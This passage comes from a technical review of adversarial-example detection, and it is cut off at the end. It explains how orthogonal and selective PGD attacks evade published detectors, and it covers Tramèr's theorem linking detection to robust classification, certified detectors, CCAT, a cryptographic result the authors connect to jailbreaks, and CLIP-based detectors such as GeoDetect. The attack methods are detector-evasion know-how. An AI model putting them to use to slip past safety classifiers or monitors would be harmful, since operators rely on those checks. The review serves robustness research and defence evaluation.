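Yin and colleagues reported that evading their best models took a mean L2 distortion of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The previous best figures were 3.68 and 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner had measured for dropout. Yin and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's joined function, but the search tended to get stuck, with the classifier's label flipping back and forth while the detectors kept rejecting the image. They replaced it with a two-stage attack that first makes the classifier wrong and then raises the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes.

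The attack's second stage could raise the wrong detector's score. Suppose the classifier now labels a cat "dog", but the "bird" detector gives a higher score than the "dog" detector. The attack keeps raising the "bird" score, but the system uses only the "dog" detector and rejects the image. The attack on the generative system had a similar problem, because it could improve its objective by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

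Tramèr and colleagues instead used a fixed target, trying each wrong class in turn. They made the classifier choose that class by a small margin, raised the score of that class's detector, and kept the best result over all the classes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images for which the system did not accept a wrong label.

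| System | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The generative system's 37% is lower than an ordinary classifier achieves with PGD adversarial training and no detector, but this detector held up best. Tramèr and colleagues first expected it to resist their attacks, and they doubt that anyone will lower these figures much further. Nothing about the design suggests gradient masking, and doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times reduced the defence's score by only one more percentage point.

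The fourth detector protects speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcription. The new attack produced the chosen transcription and passed this check every time. The median distortion rose from 41 to 46, on a scale where samples span 65,536 values.

### When the two gradients conflict

The attacks on the class detectors switch between two objectives instead of adding them together. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, developed this into a general method. Most earlier informed attacks minimise a weighted sum

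ℓ(x′) + λ · D(x′)

where ℓ is the loss for fooling the classifier, D is the detector's score and λ sets the balance. If λ is too small, the image fools the classifier but the detector catches it. If λ is too large, the search keeps lowering a score that is already well below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attacker spends a limited budget on a condition that the image already meets. A suitable λ may exist, but the attacker doesn't know it in advance, and the best value at the start of the search may be wrong by the end.

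An image with only two pixels is enough to see the problem. Suppose the target class's lead grows fastest in the direction a = (1, 0), and the detector's score grows fastest in the direction b = (1, 1). A step along a raises the lead by 1, but it also raises the detector's score by a·b = 1. The weighted sum takes the step a − λb instead:

| λ | Step | Change in lead | Change in detector's score |
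|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, −0.1) | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −3 |

Only the middle value makes progress on the classifier without alerting the detector. Orthogonal projected gradient descent reaches that step directly by removing the part of a that lies along b:

a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) · b = (1, 0) − ½ · (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

To first order, the detector's score stays the same and the lead grows at half the original rate. In effect, the projection picks a new λ at every step. If the detector's gradient grew to (10, 10) later in the search, the right weight would be 10/200 = 0.05, but a fixed λ of 0.5 would give the step (−4, −5) and reduce the lead by 4.

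Once the classifier outputs the target class, the attack starts lowering the detector's score. It takes −b and removes the component along a, which gives the step −(1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, −1). The score falls by 1 and the lead does not change.

Bryniarski and colleagues also tested a simpler version, selective gradient descent, which alternates between the two goals without projecting. In the example, its step against the detector would be (−1, −1), which also lowers the lead by 1. When the two goals are almost directly opposed, steps toward one can keep undoing progress toward the other.

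Projection also has drawbacks. In a real network, the gradients change direction as the image changes, so a long step still alters the other score. If the gradients are parallel, the projected step is zero. And if a step along one gradient would also move the other score in the attacker's favor, projection removes that benefit. With b = (−1, 1), for example, a plain step along a would raise the lead by 1 and lower the detector's score by 1. The projected step, (0.5, 0.5), raises the lead by only 0.5 and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

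### Attacks on four more detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues used both attacks on detectors that no one had broken before:

- The trapdoor or "honeypot" defence, from Shawn Shan and colleagues, plants shortcuts in the classifier during training. Small patterns of 3 × 3 squares push an image towards a given label. An attacker's gradient search should find these shortcuts first, and the detector rejects images whose internal activations point in nearly the same direction as those a planted pattern produces.
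- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA), from Philip Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network to separate benign from attacked images by their activations in the classifier's dense layers.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), from Jinyu Tian and colleagues, is a prediction-consistency check. It compares the classifier with a second one that first passes the image through a wavelet transform, on the assumption that this shifts the decision boundary and changes the prediction mainly for attacked images.
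- The SPAM detector, from Jiayang Liu and colleagues, borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It measures how the difference between two neighbouring pixels predicts the next difference along, a pattern that an attack should disturb.

They attacked SPAM on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10, choosing the target class at random from the incorrect classes. The table gives the percentage of attacks that reached the target class and passed the detector, at false positive rates of 5% and 50%. Budgets are measured in the L-infinity norm, and 0.031 is 8/255. "Reported" is the attacker's success rate in each defence's original evaluation, at a budget of 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate.

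| Detector | Reported | Attack | Budget 0.01, 5% | Budget 0.01, 50% | Budget 0.031, 5% | Budget 0.031, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 2 | orthogonal | 100 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
| Trapdoor | 2 | selective | 99.8 | 50.5 | 99.6 | 62.8 |
| DLA | at most 13 | orthogonal | 37.4 | 16.3 | 100 | 71.8 |
| DLA | at most 13 | selective | 83 | 44.1 | 100 | 86.5 |
| SID | at most 9 | orthogonal | 93.1 | 76.6 | 100 | 98.4 |
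| SID | at most 9 | selective | 91.1 | 49.1 | 100 | 88.6 |
| SPAM | 3 | orthogonal | 98.8 | 54 | 100 | 62 |

At 8/255 and 5% false positives, the better attack on each detector always succeeded, so the protected classifier's accuracy was 0%. A 50% false-positive rate is too high for practical use, but those columns show how benign the attacked images appeared to be. Random guessing would let half of them through. The trapdoor detector let through 93% at the smaller budget, so it scored most of the attacked images as more benign than the median benign image. The same detector appeared strong against single-step FGSM, a cruder attack, with an AUC of 0.994, although FGSM cut the trapdoor classifier's accuracy to 6%.

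Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial images to the inventors of the trapdoor defence and of DLA, who confirmed that the attacks worked. This was a useful check on the trapdoor result because the team had converted that defence's code to another software library. For SID, the team used its inventors' code and trained models.

The SPAM result is less direct. The detector rounds pixel differences to whole numbers, which leaves no useful gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues wrote a smooth approximation. They also replaced the original ensemble of linear classifiers with a three-layer network. Their result is good evidence that SPAM's pixel statistics do not reliably reveal adversarial examples, but they did not test the attack against the complete system that Liu and colleagues had published.

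The effect of the projection itself varied. At 5% false positives, selective steps did almost as well as orthogonal ones against the trapdoor defence and SID, so most of the gain there may come from not optimising both goals at once. Projection helped more at 50% false positives, where the attacked images had to look even more benign. Against DLA it did worse than selective steps, perhaps because the two gradients often pointed in similar directions and the projection removed useful movement. Bryniarski and colleagues did not compare either method against a weighted sum with a carefully tuned λ, so the table shows that these four detectors fail, but not that they would have withstood the older kind of attack.

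### Automating the tests

A standard attack that anyone could run on any new detector would make the field less dependent on inventors to break their own work. AutoAttack does this for ordinary classifiers, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that it cannot be applied directly to many of the thirteen defences they studied, including detectors. AutoAttack's creators had tested four of the thirteen, and in two cases their attacks succeeded only partially, while Tramèr and colleagues broke both defences completely.

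They argue that no automated tool can test defences comprehensively, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, rounding a classifier's logits very finely makes every gradient zero or undefined. An ordinary gradient attack then fails, although an attacker could still estimate the gradient by comparing the outputs for nearby images. One of the thirteen defences accidentally did something similar by applying log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which returns y unchanged but makes the computed gradients unstable.

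Bryniarski and colleagues are more hopeful about partial automation and suggest adding selective and orthogonal steps to existing tools, but they warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences. That warning is relevant to RADAR, which Lapid and colleagues both trained and tested with orthogonal PGD. By Tramèr and colleagues' reasoning, withstanding a known attack is only a sanity check, and it is even weaker evidence when the defence was trained on that attack.

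Detector papers from 2026 have continued to test against informed attackers, some more carefully than others, though the three systems discussed here are too few to judge the whole field. Vashagh and Razavi-Far partly automated their test of their verifier with refined AutoAttack examples. But the attacks on GraphRectify and the informed Carlini-Wagner attack on USAD used fixed weights, which can stall a search or send it backwards, as in the two-pixel example.

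Surveys can also repeat claims that are doubtful when the attacker knows about the detector. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe ADNet, a stand-alone detection network, as resilient to attacks on itself because it does not rely on the classifier's internal states. But Gong and colleagues' detector was also a separate network, and Carlini and Wagner still evaded it.

Better tests need not take much programming or computing time. Orthogonal PGD changes only a few lines of the standard attack, and on CIFAR-10 it ran in a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

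## The proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification

Breaking detectors one at a time cannot settle whether a strong one is possible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector that withstands every attack within a budget of ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that withstands every attack within ε/2. The conversion also works in reverse.

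He illustrates the point with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier that labels 90% of images correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 4/255. Defence B can also reject images, and reaches 90% at 8/255. Researchers would have doubted A immediately, because the best classifier trained without extra data at the time reached about 79% at 4/255. B would have been harder to judge, since detectors had no comparable baseline. The two claims are equivalent under the theorem, except in computing time.

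### Definitions

Let x be a genuine input with correct label y, and let d measure distance. A classifier f is robust on x at budget ε if f(x̂) = y for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

For detection, the proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system g, which returns either a label or the reject symbol ⊥. The system is robust on x at budget ε if

- g(x) = y, and
- g(x̂) is y or ⊥ for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

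Because of the condition on x itself, a system cannot qualify as robust by rejecting every input, and every false alarm is a failure. Robust accuracy is the share of genuine inputs on which a classifier or system is robust.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose g is robust at ε. The new classifier runs g on its input x̂. If g returns a label, the classifier returns it too. If g rejects x̂, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and returns g's label for that point. If no such point exists, it guesses.

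Suppose g is robust at ε on an input x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂.

1. If g accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If g rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty. The original x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and g accepts x.
3. The search may find some other accepted point x′ instead of x. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Since g is robust on x at ε and accepts x′, the label of x′ must also be y.

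The classifier is therefore correct in every case, even without access to x. It is robust at ε/2 on every input where g is robust at ε, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as g's at ε.

As an example, let ε = 8 and let the inputs be integers. The two genuine inputs are 0, which has label A, and 9, which has label B. Numbers below 0 get label A and numbers above 9 get label B.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
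|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector robust at 8 | A | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | B |
| Classifier robust at 4 | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |

If an attacker moves 0 to 4, the detector rejects the input. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds that the detector accepts only 0, and answers A. If the attacker moves 9 to 5, the classifier searches from 1 to 9 and answers B.

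No classifier could be robust at 8 here, because 4 is within 8 of both genuine inputs and can have only one label. The detector avoids the problem by rejecting 4. A reject option can thus increase the budget at which a model is robust by up to a factor of two.

Tramèr points out the parallel with error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to the result.

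### Turning a classifier into a detector

For the converse, suppose f is robust at ε/2. The detector accepts x̂ if f gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of it, and rejects it otherwise.

If f is robust on x at ε/2, it labels every point within ε/2 of x as y, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε, to x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ lies within ε/2 of both, so f labels it y, and the detector can accept x̂ only if f also labels every other point within ε/2 of x̂ as y.

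Applied to the classifier in the table, this rule recovers the detector above it. At 8, for instance, the points from 4 to 12 include both labels, so the detector rejects. At 9, the points from 5 to 13 are all B, so it accepts. The argument requires a midpoint, which exists in the L2 and L-infinity norms.

A classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on benign inputs as the detector. But a detector built from a classifier rejects every benign input that lies too close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on benign inputs may be no better than the classifier's robust accuracy.

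### The cost of the search

The drawback is that an exhaustive search for an accepted point is computationally infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each may move up or down by as many as four levels, the classifier has up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. A gradient search would be faster but could miss the accepted points, and then the guarantee fails.

The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast and strong detector. Such a detector would imply only that a very slow robust classifier exists, which few people would find surprising, since human vision already suggests that robust classification is possible. Tramèr argues that it would still be surprising because the conversion needs no additional training data. Nobody knows how to get more robustness from the same data by using unlimited computing time on each image.

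Tramèr offers two pieces of evidence that robust classification is limited by data rather than computation. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for an artificial task with two Gaussian distributions, a robust classifier needs more data than a standard one, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so it fails only on new images. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because other researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which computation is the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. Tramèr's theorem leaves open whether detection is easy in those tasks.

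Limits on robust classification that hold regardless of computing time also apply to detectors. If no classifier can exceed some robust accuracy at ε, no detector can exceed that accuracy at 2ε.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers reported separate error rates, so he added them up to get a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on benign images)

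Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues, for example, reported rates on CIFAR-10 of 20%, 19% and 5% at an L2 budget of 4, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, where the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. The same detector's MNIST result used a budget of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can replace one genuine digit with another.

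The table covers detectors from earlier sections. The last column is the robust accuracy of the best classifier he used for comparison, at half the detector's budget.

| Data set | Detector | Budget ε | Detector's implied robust accuracy at ε | Classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | L-infinity 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | L2 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
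| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | NIC | L-infinity 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Xu and colleagues | L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues | L-infinity 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

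Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known at the time. The margin was often very large, though it was only two points for the detector by Yu and colleagues.

In the survey, Tramèr reads more into some papers than the researchers claimed, treating detection rates as worst-case estimates even though most came from fixed attacks. Grosse and colleagues, for example, never claimed a 98% detection rate against every attacker. The comparison shows what such rates would mean if they held against an informed attacker, as readers often assume they do.

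Passing the comparison is not evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two detectors whose claims did not imply a record for robust classification, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

### The comparison in 2026

Researchers rank robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack at fixed budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models there for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, far more than in any other setting it lists. Because the proof converts a detector into a classifier that is robust at half the detector's budget, 16/255 on CIFAR-10 is the best budget at which to check a detector.

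In a March 2026 snapshot, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a large network, WideResNet-70-16, with 66.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 88.7% accuracy on benign images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the larger WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the record is higher.

Lapid and colleagues tested RADAR at 16/255, where attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 1% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. If its classifiers mislabel about 7% of benign images, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's does, its robust accuracy is at least 87%. The theorem would turn this into a classifier that is at least 87% accurate under any attack at 8/255. Some robust models in the *Auto-ART* list are only that accurate on benign images. RADAR's result would therefore imply a major breakthrough in classification, which is another reason to think that its tests missed adversarial examples.

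The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far gives no cause for such suspicion. Informed PGD attacks at 8/255 got past the whole system in at least 55% of attempts on the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly, so its robust accuracy is at most about 42%. The WideResNet-70-16 reaches 66.1% at the same perturbation size without rejecting any inputs, and its accuracy on benign images is close to that of the verifier system after false alarms. The comparison favours the WideResNet because it is a much larger network. Still, an operator who can replace the classifier may gain more from robust training than from adding a detector.

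### Detectors with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds on a given image, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks tested. It also makes the detector in the converse practical, because a certificate can replace the search through every nearby point. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes using certificates to flag every adversarial example in the test set, along with some benign images that the method cannot certify. Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST classifier with a provable error below 5.8% at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. By the converse, rejecting every input that lacks a certificate at 0.1 would give a detector with the same guarantee at 0.2.

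Interval bound propagation is a simple way to compute certificates. It starts with the range each pixel can take within the budget and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the label cannot change.

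The ranges are often wider than necessary. If a and b depend on the same pixel, so that b is always a − 0.3, the true range is only 0.7 to 0.9. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues studied how to train networks with these bounds in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, added an "abstain" class to such a network. Certification then requires only that the network choose the correct class or "abstain" for every permitted change to the image. They trained the classifier and the detector together for this goal, and report better results than interval bound propagation alone, especially when large changes are permitted.

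On CIFAR-10, the provable robust accuracy was 36.4% at 8/255 and 32.1% at 16/255. The theorem predicts these figures quite well. A certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, so the converse gives slow detectors with the same accuracies at 8/255 and 16/255. Tramèr takes the match as support for his view that, with current techniques, a reject option does little more than roughly double the budget. He also cautions that the comparison means less for certified defences, because unlimited computation would obviously help to certify a classifier.

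The guarantee comes with much lower accuracy on benign images. At 16/255, the network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues labelled only 33.6% of them correctly, which is the main reason its accuracy fell so little under attack.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) tried several abstain classes instead of one. At first the network used only a few of them, so the researchers added a training penalty that spreads adversarial examples across the abstain classes. The penalty raised certified accuracy without reducing accuracy on benign images.

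### Training the classifier to lose confidence

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) used a classifier's own confidence to detect adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial training rewards high confidence on attacked images. Their version, CCAT, trains the network to be less confident the further an image is from the original. The system rejects any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold, which they set to accept 99% of correctly classified benign images.

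Half of each training batch is benign. For the other half, PGD looks for the change δ, within an L-infinity budget ε, that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network then trains towards the probabilities

λ · (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and a change of a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and the target for the correct class is 0.35 + 0.65/10 = 0.41. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is almost exactly 0.1 for every class. Stutz and colleagues expected the network to stay unsure beyond the training budget, and so to reject larger changes and changes in other norms.

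They attacked it with methods that maximise the probability of a wrong class, and for each image kept the best result from seven attacks with many restarts. The table gives the resulting error rates in per cent. The model from ordinary adversarial training could also reject images based on its confidence. Both methods used only the smaller L-infinity budget for training.

| Data set | Training | Benign | L-infinity 0.03 | L-infinity 0.06 | L2 2.0 |
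|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ordinary adversarial | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 |
| SVHN | CCAT | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary adversarial | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 |

CCAT made fewer errors on benign images in both data sets. Its robustness carried over to larger L-infinity changes on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10.

CCAT's reported L2 error rates, which look like its greatest success, are too low. If none of an image's 3,072 values changes by more than 0.03, the L2 length of the change is at most 0.03 × √3072 = 1.66. Every image within the L-infinity budget of 0.03 is therefore also within the L2 budget of 2, so an L2 attacker could have reused all the successful L-infinity examples. CCAT's L2 error should be roughly 68% or more on CIFAR-10 and 39% or more on SVHN.

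The comparison with classifiers would not have exposed this mistake. An L2 error of 52.2% at a budget of 2 implies a classifier with about 48% robust accuracy at a budget of 1. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's survey had 66% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, so 48% at a budget of 1 looks ordinary.

The L-infinity results may also be too favourable. On SVHN, the best single attack run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, while all the runs together produced 39.1%. Against ordinary adversarial training, one run produced 52.1% and all the runs together produced 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack, but if every run misses a large share of the images that other runs can break, further runs would probably break more.

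They also tested a detector by Kimin Lee and colleagues that measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class. It was among the 14 in the survey, with an implied robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 20/255. When the detector could reject at most 1% of correctly classified benign images, its error was 94.1% at a budget of 0.03, less than half as large. However, the attacks targeted only the classifier's confidence, not the detector's score.

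### Detection and mitigation in cryptographic terms

The proof so far ignores computing time. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study parties with limited time and data. They describe a defence as an exchange of three messages:

1. A trainer learns a model f from K samples and shows it to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs, with no limit on how much they differ from genuine ones.
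3. The defender replies. In defence by detection, it either flags the batch or lets f's answers stand. In defence by mitigation, it can also replace them with its own.

The attacker and the defender may use far fewer samples than the trainer. A successful defence must meet three conditions with high probability: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the defender rarely flags ordinary batches, and, for every attacker with limited time, either the model's answers on the attacker's batch are nearly all correct or the defender flags the batch.

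For classification, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does, and that converting either into the other doesn't need a long search. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f's labels together with its flag. A mitigator becomes a detector through a prediction-consistency check, in which the defender runs the mitigator and flags the batch if the mitigator does or if its labels often differ from f's. If f is wrong on many inputs and the mitigator on few, their labels must often differ, because each input has only one correct label.

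The result does not give an efficient version of Tramèr's theorem, because a mitigator may still flag inputs, whereas the classifier in that theorem must classify every input. Gluch and Goldwasser also assume an honest trainer, so the proof does not cover a model with a hidden backdoor.

For tasks with many correct answers, such as generating text, disagreement no longer proves an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation works but detection is impossible. Each input has a difficulty level k, and a correct answer is itself an input whose level is at least k + ⌊√k⌋. Answering an input at level k takes about k training samples.

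An attacker can then attack the model by feeding each answer back in as the next question. Suppose the trainer used 10,000 samples and the model can answer questions up to about level 10,000. Near that limit, each answer is about 100 levels above its question. The attacker passes the limit after roughly 200 rounds, having drawn only a constant number of samples. The defender can answer the final question by drawing on the order of √10,000 = 100 fresh samples. The attacker cannot go much higher, because it relies on the model's answers to reach each new level.

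A detector fails because half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted, which hides their level. The attacker encrypts the hard question too, so a detector that rejects it must also reject many ordinary inputs. This holds even if the detector draws many more samples than the trainer did.

The proof relies on three cryptographic tools: encryption that allows computation on hidden data, short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. Gluch and Goldwasser connect their work to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. But they designed the task to make the separation provable, and the theorem does not show that real jailbreaks are impossible to detect.

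## GeoDetect and other detectors for vision-language models

The classifiers in the previous sections choose from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model compares images with texts, so a user can change the classes by writing new ones. CLIP, a widely used example that OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. All embeddings have the same length, so CLIP can compare an image with a text directly. Training makes the embeddings of a photograph and its own caption similar, and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar.

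CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". As Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *TTP*, describe, the probability of class c is

p(c) = exp(cos(f, g_c)/0.01) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, gⱼ)/0.01)

where f is the image's embedding and g_c is the embedding of the prompt for class c. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "cat", with cosines of 0.28 and 0.25. CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If an attack changes the cosines to 0.26 and 0.28, CLIP gives "cat" 88%. In Li and colleagues' tests on eight data sets, 100 steps of PGD reduced CLIP's average accuracy from 57.4% to 0.0%.

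The attacker doesn't need to know the classes, because pushing an image's embedding away from its original position can disrupt classification, image search and any other task that uses the embedding.

Many older detectors depend on the classes. Feinman and colleagues' kernel-density test, for example, compares an image with the training images of its predicted class. With CLIP, the classes change whenever the user writes new prompts, and image-text retrieval, which finds the best caption for an image or the best image for a caption, has no classes. A detector could use CLIP's class probabilities, but their normal range depends on the prompts. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *GeoDetect* with MCM, which uses the class probabilities to spot unfamiliar inputs. Under the same attack, MCM's AUC ranged from 0.41 on CIFAR-100 to 0.96 on STL-10.

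### GeoDetect's scores

GeoDetect compares an image's embedding with those of a random batch of benign images, the reference batch. For CLIP, the batch holds 128 images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried four scores:

- The nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance is the average distance to the k closest reference embeddings, with k = 10.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.
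- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding lies from the benign average, relative to the normal spread in each direction.
- Kernel density estimation (KDE) averages the embedding's Gaussian-kernel similarity to benign embeddings. A low value is suspicious, whereas for the other scores a high value is.

In an example with two-dimensional embeddings, reference points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k = 2, a benign image at (1, 1) is 1 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its score is 1. An attacked image at (3, 0) has its nearest neighbours at distances 2 and 3, so its score is 2.5. A threshold of 2 separates them. But if the reference batch also contained (3, 1), the attacked image's two nearest distances would be 1 and 2, so its score would fall to 1.5 and the detector would accept it.

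LID uses the ratios between the distances:

LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ log(rⱼ / r_max)]

Here rⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and r_max is the largest of the k distances. The LID is 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 8.5 for neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. LID is called a dimension because doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. An image with no close neighbours but many at a similar, larger distance therefore gets a high score.

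GeoDetect computes LID at several layers and trains a logistic regression on the values from benign and attacked images. Xingjun Ma and colleagues, including two of GeoDetect's inventors, built a similar detector for ordinary classifiers in 2018. That earlier detector did badly against high-confidence adversarial examples in Athalye and colleagues' tests.

### Why attacked embeddings might stand out

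Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that benign embeddings in vision-language models vary mainly along a few directions, and that attacks push embeddings out of the thin region that benign ones occupy. In their measurements on CLIP, attacked embeddings had more energy in the directions along which benign embeddings vary little. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on a similar signal in pixels and proved easy to evade.

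They also present a theorem that an attacked embedding is, on average, farther from a random benign one than the original was. Leaving the benign region does not guarantee this. Suppose benign embeddings are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100. If an attack moves an embedding from the end of the line to a point 4 units to the side of its midpoint, the average distance to a random benign embedding falls from 50 to about 25. The k-NN distance would still reveal the attack, because every benign embedding is at least 4 units from the attacked one, while benign embeddings have closer neighbours if the batch is large enough.

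The theory also models an attacker who moves embeddings as far as possible from the benign distribution. An attacker who knows about the detector would try to keep them close to that distribution, so the theory gives little reason to expect the detector to catch such an attack.

### Results against unaware attackers

The experiments covered two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They also covered ALBEF and TCL, which have a third encoder that fuses the image and text into a joint representation. They used five data sets for classification and two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30K and COCO, for retrieval.

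The image attacks took ten steps within an L-infinity limit of 8/255. One version targeted the image encoder's output and another the fused representation. A third attack, Co-Attack, changed the image and one token of the text together. The table gives results for ImageNet, with false positive rates measured at a threshold that catches 95% of attacks.

| Score | CLIP ResNet-50, image target: AUC | False positives | ALBEF, image target: AUC | False positives | ALBEF, fused target: AUC | False positives |
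|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 1.00 | 2% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.52 | 94% |
| LID | 0.99 | 2% | 0.92 | 29% | 0.79 | 68% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.97 | 9% | 1.00 | 0.2% | 0.81 | 65% |
| KDE | 0.99 | 7% | 0.97 | 17% | 0.67 | 82% |
| MCM | 0.86 | 60% | 0.92 | 25% | 0.63 | 98% |

GeoDetect detects attacks on the image encoder very well. All four of its scores had an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 with CLIP's ResNet-50. If they did as well against every attacker, Tramèr's theorem would give a classifier robust at 4/255 on nearly every image that CLIP labels correctly.

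The results depend heavily on what the attacker targets. When the attack targeted the fused representation, the k-NN score, which uses only the image encoder's output, did little better than guessing on ALBEF. On TCL, its AUC in the Flickr30K retrieval test was 0.33, so attacked images tended to lie closer to benign neighbours than benign images did, even though the attacker did not know about the detector. LID, which also uses the fused layers, had an AUC of 0.85 in that test.

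### Two tests with informed attackers

In the first test, the attacker tried to increase

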